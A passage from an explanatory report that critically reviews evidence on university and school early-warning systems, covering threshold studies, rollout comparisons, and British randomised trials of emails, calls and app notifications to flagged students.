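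If support has no effect and no hidden factor influences who receives it, the supported student will almost never do better in 80 or more of 100 matched pairs. With Γ = 2.5, a hidden factor could give one student in each pair 2.5 times the other's odds of receiving support. In the worst case, where that student always does better, the probability of such a result is 3 or 4 per cent, still assuming support has no effect. With Γ = 4, the supported student would be expected to do better in 80 of the 100 pairs in the worst case.

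At Massey, the reduction in failures remained statistically significant at Γ = 2.5, the highest value the team tried, so a weak hidden factor can't be the whole explanation. But advisers' knowledge can be a strong hidden factor, as in the example above, where the odds of contact are six times as high for students who have solved their problem. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, but a comparison student at Massey could appear in several pairs, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

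*Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* estimates the effect of slow early progress on dropout at 25.3 percentage points using one method of adjusting for measured confounders, and 27.4 using another. The similarity offers little reassurance because both methods rely on the same records, and a confounder missing from those records could bias both estimates.

### Comparing students on either side of a threshold

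Some universities flag every student below a fixed score. If the threshold is 40, a student with 39.9 gets a flag and one with 40.1 does not, although the two are almost the same. A regression discontinuity design uses this by fitting one line to the outcomes of students below the threshold and another to those above it, and measuring the jump where the lines meet. If s is the score, c the threshold, and F is 1 for flagged students, the model is

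Y = α + τF + β(s − c) + γ(s − c)F + error.

The coefficient τ is the size of the jump at the threshold. Researchers usually fit the lines only to students within a chosen distance of the threshold, called the bandwidth. With a narrower bandwidth, the students are more alike, but there are fewer of them.

The method assumes that, without the flag, outcomes would change smoothly across the threshold. Motivation and family problems can still affect outcomes, as long as they do not jump at the threshold. This assumption is easier to believe than the one behind matching, and researchers can partly check it by looking for an unusual cluster of students just above the threshold, which could mean that someone adjusted scores to avoid a flag. They also check that earlier grades do not jump there.

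A university can use this design while still helping everyone it flags. Campus Technology's *Developing Better Interventions for At-Risk Students* (2019) describes how John Carroll University in Ohio chose the design to test support for at-risk students, because a randomised trial would have denied help to many who needed it. However, the estimate applies only near the threshold, so tutoring that helps students with a score of 39 may do nothing for those with a score of 5.

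*How does course recommendation impact student outcomes?* (2025) examined a university that uses a score to recommend a first-year writing course to each student. The score predicted outcomes well, in that students with higher scores got better grades and passed more often. But neither grades nor pass rates jumped detectably at the threshold where the recommendation changes, so there was no sign that the recommendation itself affected how students did.

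### Evidence from Wisconsin schools

The largest study of this kind concerns secondary schools, not universities. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin gave schools a prediction of each younger pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. Pupils with a predicted chance below about 0.755 were labelled "high" risk, those above about 0.815 "low", and those in between "moderate". Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether these labels helped.

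| Change of label | Pupils near the threshold | Effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

The researchers had records for about 215,000 pupils, but each estimate used only those within 0.01 of a threshold. A gain of 5 points would be valuable, about as large as the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no gain.

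The study measured the effect of a label, since nobody knows what schools did in response. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on acting on them and did not systematically record the help that followed. If only one in five pupils with a new "high" label got extra help because of it, and the label worked only through that help, an average gain of 5 points across all of them would mean an average gain of 25 points among those helped. A small average effect could therefore mean that good support reached few pupils, or that the support did not work.

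Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores. The 11 per cent of pupils whom a full model rated as most at risk had a graduation rate of 61 per cent. When the model used only school and district information, the rate for the 11 per cent most at risk was 68 per cent. An intervention that raised the graduation rate by 5 points would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group. This argument assumes that both groups would gain equally. The threshold results cannot establish that, because they apply only to pupils near the thresholds.

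CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024), a policy brief from Indiana University, summarises a discontinuity study by Yusuf Canbolat in a large urban school district. The early-warning system reduced chronic absence by 1.3 percentage points among better-off pupils and had no significant effect among disadvantaged ones. The brief suggests that disadvantaged pupils face obstacles that schools alone cannot remove. However, a significant effect in only one group does not prove that the two groups responded differently.

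### Thresholds at universities

*Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance* (Klenke, Massing and colleagues, 2021) examines a compulsory statistics course at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. In 2019, the teachers used a trained model to predict each student's chance of passing from three online tests. Students with a predicted chance below 40 per cent got a warning email eight weeks before the first exam date. The teachers also considered general activity in some cases, so the threshold changed the probability of a warning without fully determining it. This fuzzy design estimates the effect of a warning by dividing the jump in results at the threshold by the jump in the share of students warned.

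The email raised exam scores by an estimated 0.19 points out of 60, with a standard error of 4.89. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 10, which is too wide to show whether the email was useless or very effective. The estimate was based on 126 students with predicted chances from 14.5 to 65.5 per cent, a broad range for a method that relies on students being nearly alike.

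Only 183 of the 608 warned students sat an exam, compared with about four in five of the others. Most of that gap probably reflects differences between the students that existed before the email. But if the email led some weak students to postpone, it would have raised the warned group's average without anyone learning more. Klenke and colleagues suggest studying the effect on withdrawal in future, but they could have started by using exam attendance as an outcome for all the students.

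The University of South Carolina referred introductory economics students to a support centre if they had under 70 per cent for quizzes and homework after four weeks. The centre offered them optional tutoring and an optional meeting with a trained student adviser. *Early Intervention in College Classes and Improved Student Outcomes* (Gordanier, Hauk and Sankaran, 2018) compared students' results on 20 final-exam questions that every class shared. At the threshold, referral raised scores by 7.6 percentage points (standard error 3.4), or about one and a half questions. This main estimate used 228 students and has a confidence interval of about 1 to 14 points.

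Business and economics majors just below 70 per cent might have worked harder even without a referral, because they need that mark in the course. To test this, the researchers looked at the previous year's students, who received no referrals, and found a jump of only 1.0 point (standard error 3.7). Only nine students in the whole sample withdrew, too few to matter much.

The gain is still large enough to warrant caution. Across the business school's classes, 42 per cent of referred students visited the centre. If the same share did here and only visits helped, visitors would have gained about 18 points on average, more than the standard deviation of scores. The referral message may have motivated students who never visited, or the true effect may be at the lower end of the interval.

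Students who scored below average on a mathematics test taken before college gained 17.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the rest. The subgroups had only 97 and 131 students, but the difference suggests that among students with the same marks in week four, the less prepared ones may benefit more from tutoring. A risk score based only on those marks would not distinguish them from better-prepared students.

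Threshold studies can also cast doubt on whether a strong warning sign causes dropout. *The Causal Effect of First-Time Academic Failure on University Dropout* (2026) compares students just below and just above the pass mark in a first course attempt. Those who narrowly failed were less likely to drop out over the next 12 and 24 months. Near the pass mark, where students are similar, failing does not seem to cause dropout. This evidence would be weaker if examiners had raised some borderline marks, because the students they chose to pass might differ from those they did not.

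Students who leave can complicate these studies too. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) discusses a Canadian university that puts students on academic probation when their grades fall below a threshold, after which they must improve or face suspension. Later grades exist only for students who stay, so comparing them can give a misleading estimate of probation's effect if probation affects who leaves.

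### Rollouts analysed after the fact

When a university introduces a scheme in some colleges before others, researchers can compare the change in results between the two groups. Suppose the pass rate rises from 70 to 76 per cent in the colleges that start early, and from 71 to 75 per cent in those still waiting. The estimated effect is 6 − 4, or 2 percentage points. This method, difference in differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. That assumption would be wrong if the early colleges volunteered because they were already improving. Once every college has joined, the early colleges are no longer a reliable comparison for the late ones, because the scheme may still be changing their results.

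A public university in California combined a rollout with a threshold. From 2009, first-year students with a grade average below 2.0 after their first term had to attend a two-hour coaching workshop in small groups, then either meet their coach once or use another campus service. Four of the six colleges took part in the first year, and all six from the next. Canaan, Fischer and colleagues (2022), in *Keep Me In, Coach*, could not simply measure the jump at 2.0, because the same threshold also triggered academic probation. They subtracted the jump among earlier students, who had faced probation without coaching:

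effect = jump with probation and coaching − jump with probation alone.

Coaching lowered first-year dropout by an estimated 8.5 percentage points among students just below 2.0. The estimate is the change in the dropout gap between students just below 2.0 and those just above it after coaching began. In a hypothetical example, if students just below 2.0 had been 5 points more likely to leave before coaching and were 3.5 points less likely afterwards, the effect would be −8.5 points. Students could not enrol for the spring term until they had finished the programme, so almost everyone took part and the result does not depend on who chose to attend.

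This comparison assumes that the effect of probation stayed the same over time. The students who faced probation alone came mainly from the 2007 and 2008 intakes, and coaching began during a deep recession, which may have changed how students responded to the threat of dismissal.

Some of the later results are surprisingly large. Among lower-income students, coaching raised the six-year graduation rate by 13.6 percentage points and earnings seven to nine years after entry by about 30 per cent. If the extra graduates accounted for the whole increase in earnings, each would have to earn roughly three times what they otherwise would. Better grades may have raised other students' pay as well, but the gain is still large for a two-hour workshop and one follow-up.

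Comparing a new intake with an earlier one gives weaker evidence when there is no threshold for support or group still waiting to receive it. Susnjak and colleagues summarise a study at the University of Newcastle in Australia that matched students from 2019 with students from 2021, whose course used a prediction and support system. The 2021 group had a higher pass rate, but average marks did not differ significantly. The pandemic began between the two years, and matching on age, gender and entry scores cannot remove its effects.

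### Simulating a policy from data without interventions

In the framework that da Silva and colleagues built on Open University data, the user chooses how far support lowers the weekly risk of withdrawing, so no matched group or threshold is needed. The table shows the framework's results for a rule that starts two weeks of support after a student goes a week without LMS activity.

| Assumed cut in weekly risk while support is active | Extra students remaining at week 18 |
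|---|---|
| 8% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 2.7 points |
| 60% | 8.7 points |

The first row amounts to about 106 more students among the 9,778 enrolments in the test data. The team chose 8 per cent as a cautious figure because it falls within a published range of medium-sized effects for education programmes. But that range is measured in standard deviations of test scores, and an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is not the same as an 8 per cent lower risk of withdrawing.

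A second version recalculates the risk as if the student had just used the LMS again, instead of setting the reduction directly, and produces a gain of 1.2 points. This assumes that an inactive student persuaded to log in would have the same risk as one who logged in unprompted, so the result is weaker evidence than it may appear, even though the number comes partly from the data.

Da Silva and colleagues call their results "model-implied structural contrasts, not causal effects", because the data are observational and the user sets the strength of the support. All 216 of their combinations of rules and schedules gave results in the same direction, but this mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

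When the team repeatedly resampled the students, the 8 per cent scenario had an average gain of 0.97 points, with an interval from 0.96 to 0.99. This interval is narrow, but it excludes even the original estimate of 1.08 and does not account for the largest uncertainty, which is whether real support would reduce withdrawals at all.

The framework is more useful for planning when to help. The estimated risk of withdrawing is highest in week 1, at about 2.4 per cent, and is about 1 per cent in weeks 3 and 4, so a rule that waits for a full week of inactivity will miss some of the students who leave earliest. A university could learn this from the model without assuming anything about how well its support works.

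### Where these results agree with trials

In these studies, a warning or label alone had no clearly measurable effect. Results for the Duisburg-Essen email, the writing-course recommendation and the Wisconsin labels were all compatible with zero, though only some of the studies could have detected a modest gain. The clearest improvements came with tutoring in South Carolina and compulsory coaching in California. *Student Coaching* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2018), a randomised trial with more than 4,000 students at a large Canadian university, similarly found large effects on academic results from one-on-one coaching and none from text messages or an online exercise.

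The South Carolina result is harder to reconcile with trials of optional help. Gordanier and colleagues cite an experiment in which postcards advertising peer tutoring raised attendance by about 7 per cent but did not improve performance. In another study they cite, short visits to community college mathematics classes increased the use of tutoring and reduced withdrawals without raising the overall pass rate. A personal referral after four weeks of poor marks may work better than general advertising. The threshold study's estimate also comes only from students who had missed no more than a quarter of their classes.

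Massey's results are also more favourable than those of Curtin University's randomised trial with first-year students, which used a similar mix of emails, texts and phone calls and did not significantly improve grades. Both results could be right, because Massey's staff chose whom to help and could tailor support to each student, and most of the students in its evaluation were further into their degrees. But remaining bias in Massey's comparison could also explain the difference, and the groups already differed in failures before the contact, which suggests that some bias remains.

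The findings from schools may disagree less than they appear to. Perdomo and colleagues describe an American trial of 73 schools and roughly 38,000 pupils that assigned about half the schools to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions. Neither trial measured on-time graduation, which was the outcome in Wisconsin, and the estimated gain there is compatible with zero.

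## Trials of messages and phone calls to flagged students

The two American trials of early-warning systems assigned whole schools at random. A university can assign individual students, and since 2022 several British universities have randomised the emails, app notifications and phone calls that follow a flag. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in motivation, health and anything else the records leave out, so any later difference between them comes from either the contact or chance.

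TASO commissioned five of these trials. Only two, at Northumbria University and the University of Staffordshire, had a comparison group that got no message. In the other three, at Nottingham Trent, Sheffield Hallam and the University of East Anglia, every flagged student was due an email. Those trials tested whether one form of contact works better than another, so they could not show whether contact works at all.

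Because staff do not know in advance whom a system will flag, all the universities except Northumbria first assigned every eligible student to a group, and the evaluators later analysed those who were flagged. The comparison is fair as long as both groups get the same treatment up to the first flag.

### What a phone call adds to an email

Nottingham Trent compared an automatic support call with an email inviting the student to request one. In the first group, 41 per cent of students answered a call, compared with 3 per cent in the second. The table shows the estimated effect of being assigned an automatic call, with confidence intervals calculated from TASO's standard errors.

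| Outcome at Nottingham Trent | Effect of the automatic call | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement rating (1 to 5), ten days after the flag | +0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 |
| Engagement rating, first four weeks of next term | −0.04 | −0.12 to 0.03 |
| Share of timetabled sessions attended after the flag | −0.1 points | −2.1 to 1.9 |
| Another alert in the same term | −2 points | −7 to 3 |

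The attendance result is precise enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 1.9 percentage points among students who were attending roughly one session in seven. The automatic call led to just 38 extra conversations per 100 students, so if only a conversation can help, the gain per conversation could be as large as 5 points (1.9 divided by 0.38), or one more session in every 20. The next-term result is harder to interpret because some students in the email group had also had calls by then.

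In this trial, the system flagged 7.8 per cent of the students assigned to the call and 8.7 per cent of those assigned to the email, although neither group had yet been contacted. With more than 13,000 students in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred trials, though TASO describes the proportions as generally balanced. The email group also had a larger share of art and design students. The flagged groups were otherwise similar on the characteristics TASO checked, and the analysis adjusted for department, so any resulting bias is probably small.

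On 7 November 2022, staff also mistakenly gave 170 students the wrong form of contact. Leaving those students out changed the results only slightly.

Sheffield Hallam ran a trial on almost the same question in the same term. Its system flagged students who had gone 14 days in a row without engaging with their course, online or in person, and staff checked for flags in weeks 4 and 7. TASO's *Final analysis report Learner analytics Randomised Controlled Trial (Sheffield Hallam University)* (2023) covers 514 flagged students in three departments. Both groups in the trial got an email listing sources of support. One group also got a text announcing a phone call, followed by an attempted call.

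For each module, the system rated a student's online activity and attendance separately as red, amber or green. The main outcome was the share of a student's ratings that were red in week 9. All the estimated effects were small and none was statistically significant. A simple comparison of 514 students can reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

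The second round of calls came late, which made a benefit harder to find. Staff planned the calls for week 8 but made them partway through week 9, the week of the main measurement, so students first flagged in week 7 had almost no time to respond before the evaluators counted the ratings. The trial also measured red ratings in week 12, which gave those students more time to respond, and found no significant benefit then either.

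Sheffield Hallam had earlier piloted its calls with 228 students, and only 6 per cent of them thought the call was not useful at all. These ratings don't show whether the calls worked, because students can appreciate a call and still not go back to class, or they may have got as much from the email. A university that ran only the pilot would probably still have judged the calls a success.

### Short and long emails at East Anglia

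TASO's *Improving student wellbeing using analytics* (2026) covers three later trials, all run in autumn 2024 or soon after. Each university sent students with low engagement a message about wellbeing support, on the theory that poor wellbeing was keeping them from their studies.

The University of East Anglia already sent students with low attendance an email of about 700 words, but staff suspected that nobody read it. The university therefore tested a version of about 100 words in a trial with 3,631 full-time undergraduates in five schools of study. A third of them were flagged because their attendance was below 60 per cent in the first five weeks. In week 7, the university sent the short email to 613 of the flagged students and the long one to the other 600.

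Both emails had a link for students to confirm that they had read the message. In the short-email group 28 per cent clicked it, compared with 8 per cent in the long-email group, a difference of about 21 points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 17 to 25). Some of the difference may be due to how easy the link was to find, because a student could read half of the long email without reaching it.

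The groups did not differ in later attendance or in the share of days on which students used the LMS. This is weak evidence about wellbeing emails in general, because the trial would have shown the same result if both versions had raised attendance by 10 points. TASO nevertheless counts the trial among three in which messages "had no measurable impact" on engagement, a conclusion that requires a comparison with students who received no email.

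The university could still reasonably switch to the short email, which costs no more to send and reaches more people. Staff's one reservation was that the short version lacked urgency and gave no clear guidance on what to do next.

### An app notification at Staffordshire

TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (University of Staffordshire)* (2026) describes a trial in which the university checked the attendance of 2,277 first-year students three times in their first semester. Students in one group got a notification in the university's app, Beacon, if they had attended less than 60 per cent of classes in the previous two weeks. The notification pointed them to their attendance data and to services such as counselling, careers advice and financial support. The comparison group could see the same data and use the same services, but got no notification.

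Over the semester, 327 students in the notification group and 333 in the comparison group fell below the threshold at least once. The table gives the estimated effects for these 660 students and for everyone in the trial, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome at Staffordshire | Students below the threshold | All students |
|---|---|---|
| Logins to the LMS | +0.16 (−0.49 to 0.81) | +0.34 (−0.09 to 0.77) |
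| Attendance, in points | +1.8 (−3.6 to 7.1) | +0.8 (−1.6 to 3.2) |
| Attended a support appointment, in points | −1 (−3 to 0) | −0.3 (−2.1 to 1.4) |
| Moved to "tiered support", in points | +5 (1 to 9) | +1 (0 to 2) |

The attendance result for the 660 students is inconclusive. It is compatible with a loss of almost 4 points or a gain of 7, and a gain that large would easily justify the effort of sending a notification.

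The estimated increase of 0.34 logins across all students is most likely due to chance, although TASO suggests that the results for all students may be more reliable because of problems in how the university applied the threshold. Only 29 per cent of students ever fell below the threshold, and the others could not have got a notification. If the notification added 0.16 logins for each student below the threshold, the average across all students should rise by about 0.05. Most of the 0.34 must therefore come from students who were never due a message.

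A data error also kept the second notification from students who first fell below the threshold at the second check. It affected at most 103 students, because 157 students in the notification group were below the threshold at that check and at least 54 of them had also been below it at the first. TASO's figure of 158 is therefore wrong. The error could still have affected almost a third of the 327 students the university meant to notify, and some of those affected never got a message.

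The evaluators also tested whether the notification worked better for some groups than for others. It seemed to work better for students over 21, raising their attendance by 6 points more than younger students' (interval 1 to 11), and worse for students from one of the less deprived groups of neighbourhoods and for those in the "other" ethnic category. These were the three significant results in 38 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two, so none of them is a good reason to choose whom to notify.

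The only significant result among the main outcomes was that more students in the notification group reached tiered support, a series of more active contacts for students whose attendance drops below 10 per cent and who have stopped logging in. This result is hard to classify as good or bad. It could mean that more students got intensive help, but students qualify for that help by disengaging almost completely, so the notification may have made things worse. The result may also be due to chance. If a notification has no effect on any of four unrelated outcomes, there is still a nearly one in five chance that at least one of them will look significant.

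### Whether early withdrawal is a success

Curtin University's trial with first-year students raises the same difficulty with a more important outcome. Its only clear effect was that more medium-risk students withdrew from a unit before the fee deadline, so whether the scheme succeeded depends almost entirely on how we judge those withdrawals.

Whether a rise in withdrawals is good or bad depends on how the students who withdrew would have done if they had stayed. Suppose a scheme doubles withdrawals from 10 to 20 in every 100 flagged students. The table shows two ways this could happen.

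| Result per 100 flagged students | Withdraw | Pass | Fail | Pass rate among those who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 10 | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Scheme removes likely failures | 20 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Scheme removes likely passes | 20 | 50 | 30 | 63% |

In the second row, ten students avoid paying for a unit they would have failed, while in the third, ten give up a unit they would have passed. Withdrawals are the same in both rows, so an evaluator has to count passes and failures among everyone assigned to each group. If withdrawals rise and the number of passes stays the same, the scheme has, on balance, turned failures into withdrawals.

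A student can also weigh the fee against the chance of passing. Let F be the fee that withdrawing saves, V the value of a pass to the student, and q the probability that a student who withdraws would have passed. Withdrawing is worthwhile on average if

F > qV.

If a pass is worth twice the fee, withdrawing has the higher expected value when the student's chance of passing is below 50 per cent. The formula leaves out the time the student saves and the damage a failure does to an academic record, which are further reasons to withdraw. It also leaves out the risk that a student who drops one unit may not come back for the next.

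Flagged students can still be likely to pass, as Curtin's later-year students were. If a message made a random selection of such students withdraw, most of those who left would otherwise have passed. Withdrawals are unlikely to be random, because students who know they are in trouble have more reason to leave. But students must decide at the end of Week 4, when many have not yet had a mark, and they may give a university message calling them "at risk" more weight than a count of clicks deserves.

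Curtin's result is a success if the extra withdrawals came mainly from students who would have failed, as the Australian Centre for Student Equity and Success assumes. That assumption is reasonable for students with very little activity, but less so for medium-risk students, the group in which withdrawals rose.

An early withdrawal can help the student even if the university loses the fee, so evaluators should decide before a trial whether to count one as good, bad or dependent on what the student does next. Otherwise it is too easy to decide after seeing whether withdrawals rose or fell.

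The five British trials mostly avoided this problem by measuring activity. None used marks or passes as an outcome. Northumbria measured withdrawal, and Nottingham Trent planned to but did not have the data in time for its analysis. Activity data are available within days and cover almost every student, but activity is only a step towards passing. It is also the easiest outcome for a message to change, since a student can respond to an email with one login. The lack of any clear rise in logins is therefore more discouraging than the same result would be for an outcome that is harder to change, such as exam marks.

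### Finding students by survey or by analytics

Northumbria University compared two ways of choosing students for wellbeing support, asking them how they felt and using its early-warning model. TASO's *Analytics for Wellbeing Trials (Northumbria University, Newcastle)* (2026) covers 13,122 students who consented to take part. At enrolment, they completed the WHO-5, a questionnaire with five statements about mood over the previous two weeks, scored from 0 to 100. The university's model separately estimated each student's chance of a good outcome, such as progressing to the next year, from learning management system activity, attendance, grades and other records.

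The trial had three groups:

- In the survey group (4,367 students), the university treated the 692 students with a wellbeing score below 50 as at risk.
- In the analytics group (4,367 students), it treated the 421 students with a predicted chance below 75 per cent as at risk.
- The control group (4,388 students) got no email, whatever their scores.

In October 2024, each at-risk student in the first two groups got an email, chosen at random, that offered either one-to-one counselling or an online self-help programme called SilverCloud. Everyone else in those groups got a general email about wellbeing support.

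The two methods identified mostly different students. Across the whole trial, 3,093 students were at risk by at least one definition, but only 261 by both.

| | Predicted chance below 75% | Predicted chance 75% or higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing score below 50 | 261 | 1,825 | 2,086 |
| Wellbeing score 50 or higher | 1,007 | 10,029 | 11,036 |
| Total | 1,268 | 11,854 | 13,122 |

The model flags 261 of the 2,086 students with low wellbeing scores, not many more than the 202 or so expected by chance if the two measures were unrelated. As a test for low wellbeing, it has a recall of 12.5 per cent. Its precision is 21 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for flagging students at random.

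This mismatch counts against using the model to decide who needs counselling, but not against its ability to predict who will leave, since the developers did not build it to detect low mood. Students completed the survey between four and twelve weeks before the emails went out, so changes in their mood may explain part of the mismatch.

Neither method significantly increased the use of support. By December, the share of students who had referred themselves to counselling or SilverCloud was an estimated 0.4 percentage points higher in each emailed group than in the control group. Withdrawals and later risk scores did not differ significantly either.

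Among all the emailed students, 338 of 8,734 (3.9 per cent) filled in the questionnaire that the counselling service gives to people who register, compared with 163 of 4,388 (3.7 per cent) in the control group. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.5 to 0.8, so emailing everyone in this way does not bring many more people to counselling. But most of these students got only the general email, and the comparison cannot rule out a large effect of the targeted one. If the true gain were 0.8 points and came entirely from the 1,113 students who got a targeted email, it would be 6 or 7 points among them.

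The evaluators' calculations confirm that the trial could have missed such an effect. Fewer students than expected met either definition of risk, so the trial could reliably detect only effects on at-risk students of at least 0.26 standard deviations in the survey group and 0.42 in the analytics group. For an outcome as rare as registering for counselling, effects of that size would mean roughly doubling the rate or more.

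The university hoped the emails would prompt students to seek help who would not otherwise ask for it, perhaps before their problems became severe. Students who register for counselling complete a standard measure of distress, on which higher scores are worse. The average was 20.6 for emailed students and 21.3 for the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Counselling staff thought the emails were reaching students at an earlier stage, but these scores do not clearly support that.

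The method of choosing students did seem to affect how many responded to the email offering counselling. Among those who got it, 8.9 per cent of students chosen by survey clicked on a link, compared with 1.9 per cent of those chosen by analytics. The analytics group was also less likely to open the email, but even among students who opened it, 15 per cent (31 of 203) of the survey group clicked, compared with 5 per cent (4 of 81) of the analytics group.

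This fits the earlier argument that knowing a student's particular problem can be more useful than predicting failure. A student who has just reported feeling low has an obvious reason to consider counselling, while one with a low predicted chance of continuing might need money, maths tuition or a different course. But there were few clicks, and a student who clicks a link may not go on to get help.

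The wording of the email may matter too. Nine per cent of at-risk students who got the counselling email registered for counselling, compared with 6 per cent of those who got the SilverCloud email. The university assigned the emails at random, but the interval for the difference runs from about zero to 6 percentage points. Even if the difference is real, the counselling email may only have drawn in students who would otherwise have chosen self-help.

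### No effect, or too little data

When a result is not statistically significant, the confidence interval helps to show whether the contact does almost nothing or the trial was too small to tell. At Nottingham Trent, the interval for attendance excludes any average gain above 2 points, so an automatic call adds little or nothing to an email on that measure. At Staffordshire, the interval extends to a gain of 7 points, so the notification could be useless or quite effective.

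The smallest effect worth paying for depends on what the intervention costs. In the earlier example, a £10 call was worth making if it raised the chance of passing by half a percentage point. None of these trials measured passing, and none could have detected an effect that small, so they do not prove that cheap messages are a waste of money.

Although a message may cost nothing to send, TASO points out that the analytics system behind it can be expensive, and advises universities to do their own calculations. A university that already has such a system for recording attendance might reasonably keep sending free notifications, but it would need much better evidence to buy one for that purpose.

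Some trials elsewhere have had more favourable results. Herodotou and co-authors reported in 2020 that contacting at-risk students improved retention at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. A trial of an email plus a phone call in economics at the University of Waikato in New Zealand also had a positive result. In a 2026 trial at Politecnico di Milano, messages raised students' interest in tutoring.

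These results are compatible with the British ones. Distance students may have less routine contact with staff, so a message or call could add more to their support. Interest in tutoring is an early step, like the clicks at East Anglia, which rose sharply with no detectable change in attendance. The Milan result would be more persuasive if the extra interest led to more tutoring and then to more passes.

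### Why contact changed so little

The universities interviewed a small number of students and staff about how people had reacted to the messages. East Anglia interviewed two students and three staff, Staffordshire interviewed nine students and five staff, and Northumbria held a discussion with six counselling staff. Staffordshire invited 180 students in its first three rounds and only five agreed, so the students who took part were probably more engaged than most of those the university wanted to reach. These accounts suggest explanations but cannot show how common each one is.

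The simplest explanation is that many students never read the message. At Northumbria, students opened 18 per cent of all emails and about half of the targeted ones. Counselling staff there blamed the number of emails students receive. Staffordshire used its app instead of email, but students told interviewers they could easily miss a notification and would pay more attention to an email from a lecturer. Changing the sender may therefore matter more than changing the channel, but none of these trials tested a change of sender.

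Staffordshire's notification sent students to a page of attendance data in the app. Several students who read the message found the figures unclear and the colours hard to tell apart, and said they would probably close the app without doing anything. The students liked the message itself, and one said it "made me want to attend lessons more". Attendance in the trial did not clearly rise, so that reaction may have been unusual or short-lived.

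The support offered also did not always suit the student's problem. One East Anglia student had a single call with a wellbeing adviser and later realised that the service was for immediate difficulties, while theirs were long-term and academic. Another already knew about the wellbeing service and did not feel they needed it. Staff and students at East Anglia and Staffordshire pointed out that people miss classes for many reasons other than poor wellbeing.

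TASO draws the same conclusion about the theory behind the messages. The universities had assumed that money worries and academic difficulties harm a student's wellbeing, and that poor wellbeing then reduces attendance. If so, wellbeing support should bring students back to class. But if money worries directly reduce both wellbeing and attendance, counselling could make a student feel better without changing how often they attend. The trials could not test the first step of the theory because too few students answered the follow-up wellbeing surveys: eight at East Anglia and 93 at Staffordshire.

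Some messages came late. East Anglia emailed students in week 7 about their attendance since week 1. One student said that after missing the first two weeks, "you start to feel like you can't attend anymore". Staff also wanted to act earlier and to use a higher attendance threshold, but recognised that this would give advisers more work. Northumbria's emails went out around half-term, when fewer counsellors were available.

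Students can also take a message as a reprimand. A Northumbria counsellor described a student whose emails about poor attendance came from an address labelled "student conduct". Colleagues suggested that contact about attendance reminds some students of being in trouble at school. At Staffordshire, one student was embarrassed about missing classes and another was angry that the university was watching, although most of the students staff spoke to were receptive.

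Talking to someone does not remove all these obstacles. An East Anglia staff member who had held about 500 meetings with students estimated that only half of those who promised to re-engage did so. One student there thought the university should force people to attend a meeting, because many will not ask for help they need. A Staffordshire student thought that being summoned would put anxious people off, and another student at East Anglia did not want to discuss personal struggles with a stranger.

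These disagreements are a reason to test different offers as well as different wordings. A university could ask flagged students what problems they are having, then randomly assign half of them to an immediate appointment with the relevant service and send the others the usual list of links. It could also test whether the same message works better in week 2 or week 5. TASO suggests measuring wellbeing at enrolment, when most students respond, and directing those with low scores to support straight away. At Northumbria, students who told the university they felt low waited at least four weeks for a reply.

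## Trials of risk information and advising

Some trials have tested more than messages. In a few, counsellors or students saw the prediction itself. In others, students got more time with an adviser, who usually had a risk score or alert to help decide whom to see.

### An accurate score that did not help counsellors

Plak and colleagues' *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (2021) describes a randomised field experiment at a large Dutch university. An early-warning system gave student counsellors risk information about individual first-year students so they could step in before a student dropped out. The system accurately predicted who was at risk, but counselling that used it did not reduce dropout or improve academic performance.

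This is the clearest example of accurate prediction without a detectable benefit. The experiment tested what the risk information added to counselling, so it does not show that counselling is useless. Counsellors may already have known from grades and conversations who was struggling, or they may have learned something new but had nothing better to offer. Plak and colleagues suggest that solving the underlying problem might also require feedback that people can act on and recommended counselling practices, neither of which a risk score contains.

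### A large gain from advisers' emails

Rust and Motz (2026), in *Incorporating an LMS learning analytic into proactive advising*, report a much better result with a much simpler score. Their trial took place at Indiana University's Indianapolis campus in autumn 2020. Motz (2024), in *Clicking into Place*, gives the formula:

score = (assignments submitted − assignments due) / assignments due + active time in the LMS / assignments due.

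Every other week, the team ranked first-year students by this score, and advisers emailed those in the lowest quarter. In the first email, the adviser mentioned receiving a report that the student might be missing deadlines or spending too little time in the LMS, expressed confidence in the student, and linked to a page for booking a meeting. Students flagged in all three rounds got a more worried message that mentioned ways to protect their grade average.

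The experiment included 458 students who had not yet entered a major. According to the paper's abstract, the treatment group's average term grade was nearly a third of a grade point higher than the comparison group's. Treated students also got fewer Ds and Fs, withdrew from fewer courses, and had an "80% higher likelihood" of staying enrolled.

Unizin, a consortium of universities that shares the score with its members, describes the last figure as an 80 per cent increase in the odds of staying. It could not be an 80 per cent increase in the probability if more than 56 per cent of the comparison group stayed, because the treatment group's rate would then exceed 100 per cent. Motz's slides give the increase in persistence as 18 per cent. If both figures describe the same outcome, about 66 per cent of the comparison group and 78 per cent of the treatment group stayed, a gain of about 12 percentage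 points.

The size of the gain in grades is uncertain. If the two groups were equal in size and grades had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.5 grade points. The students had plenty of room to improve. Indiana University reports that contacted students' grades were about 20 per cent higher than the control group's, which implies that the control group averaged roughly 1.6 on a four-point scale, below a C.

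### Why the two trials may differ

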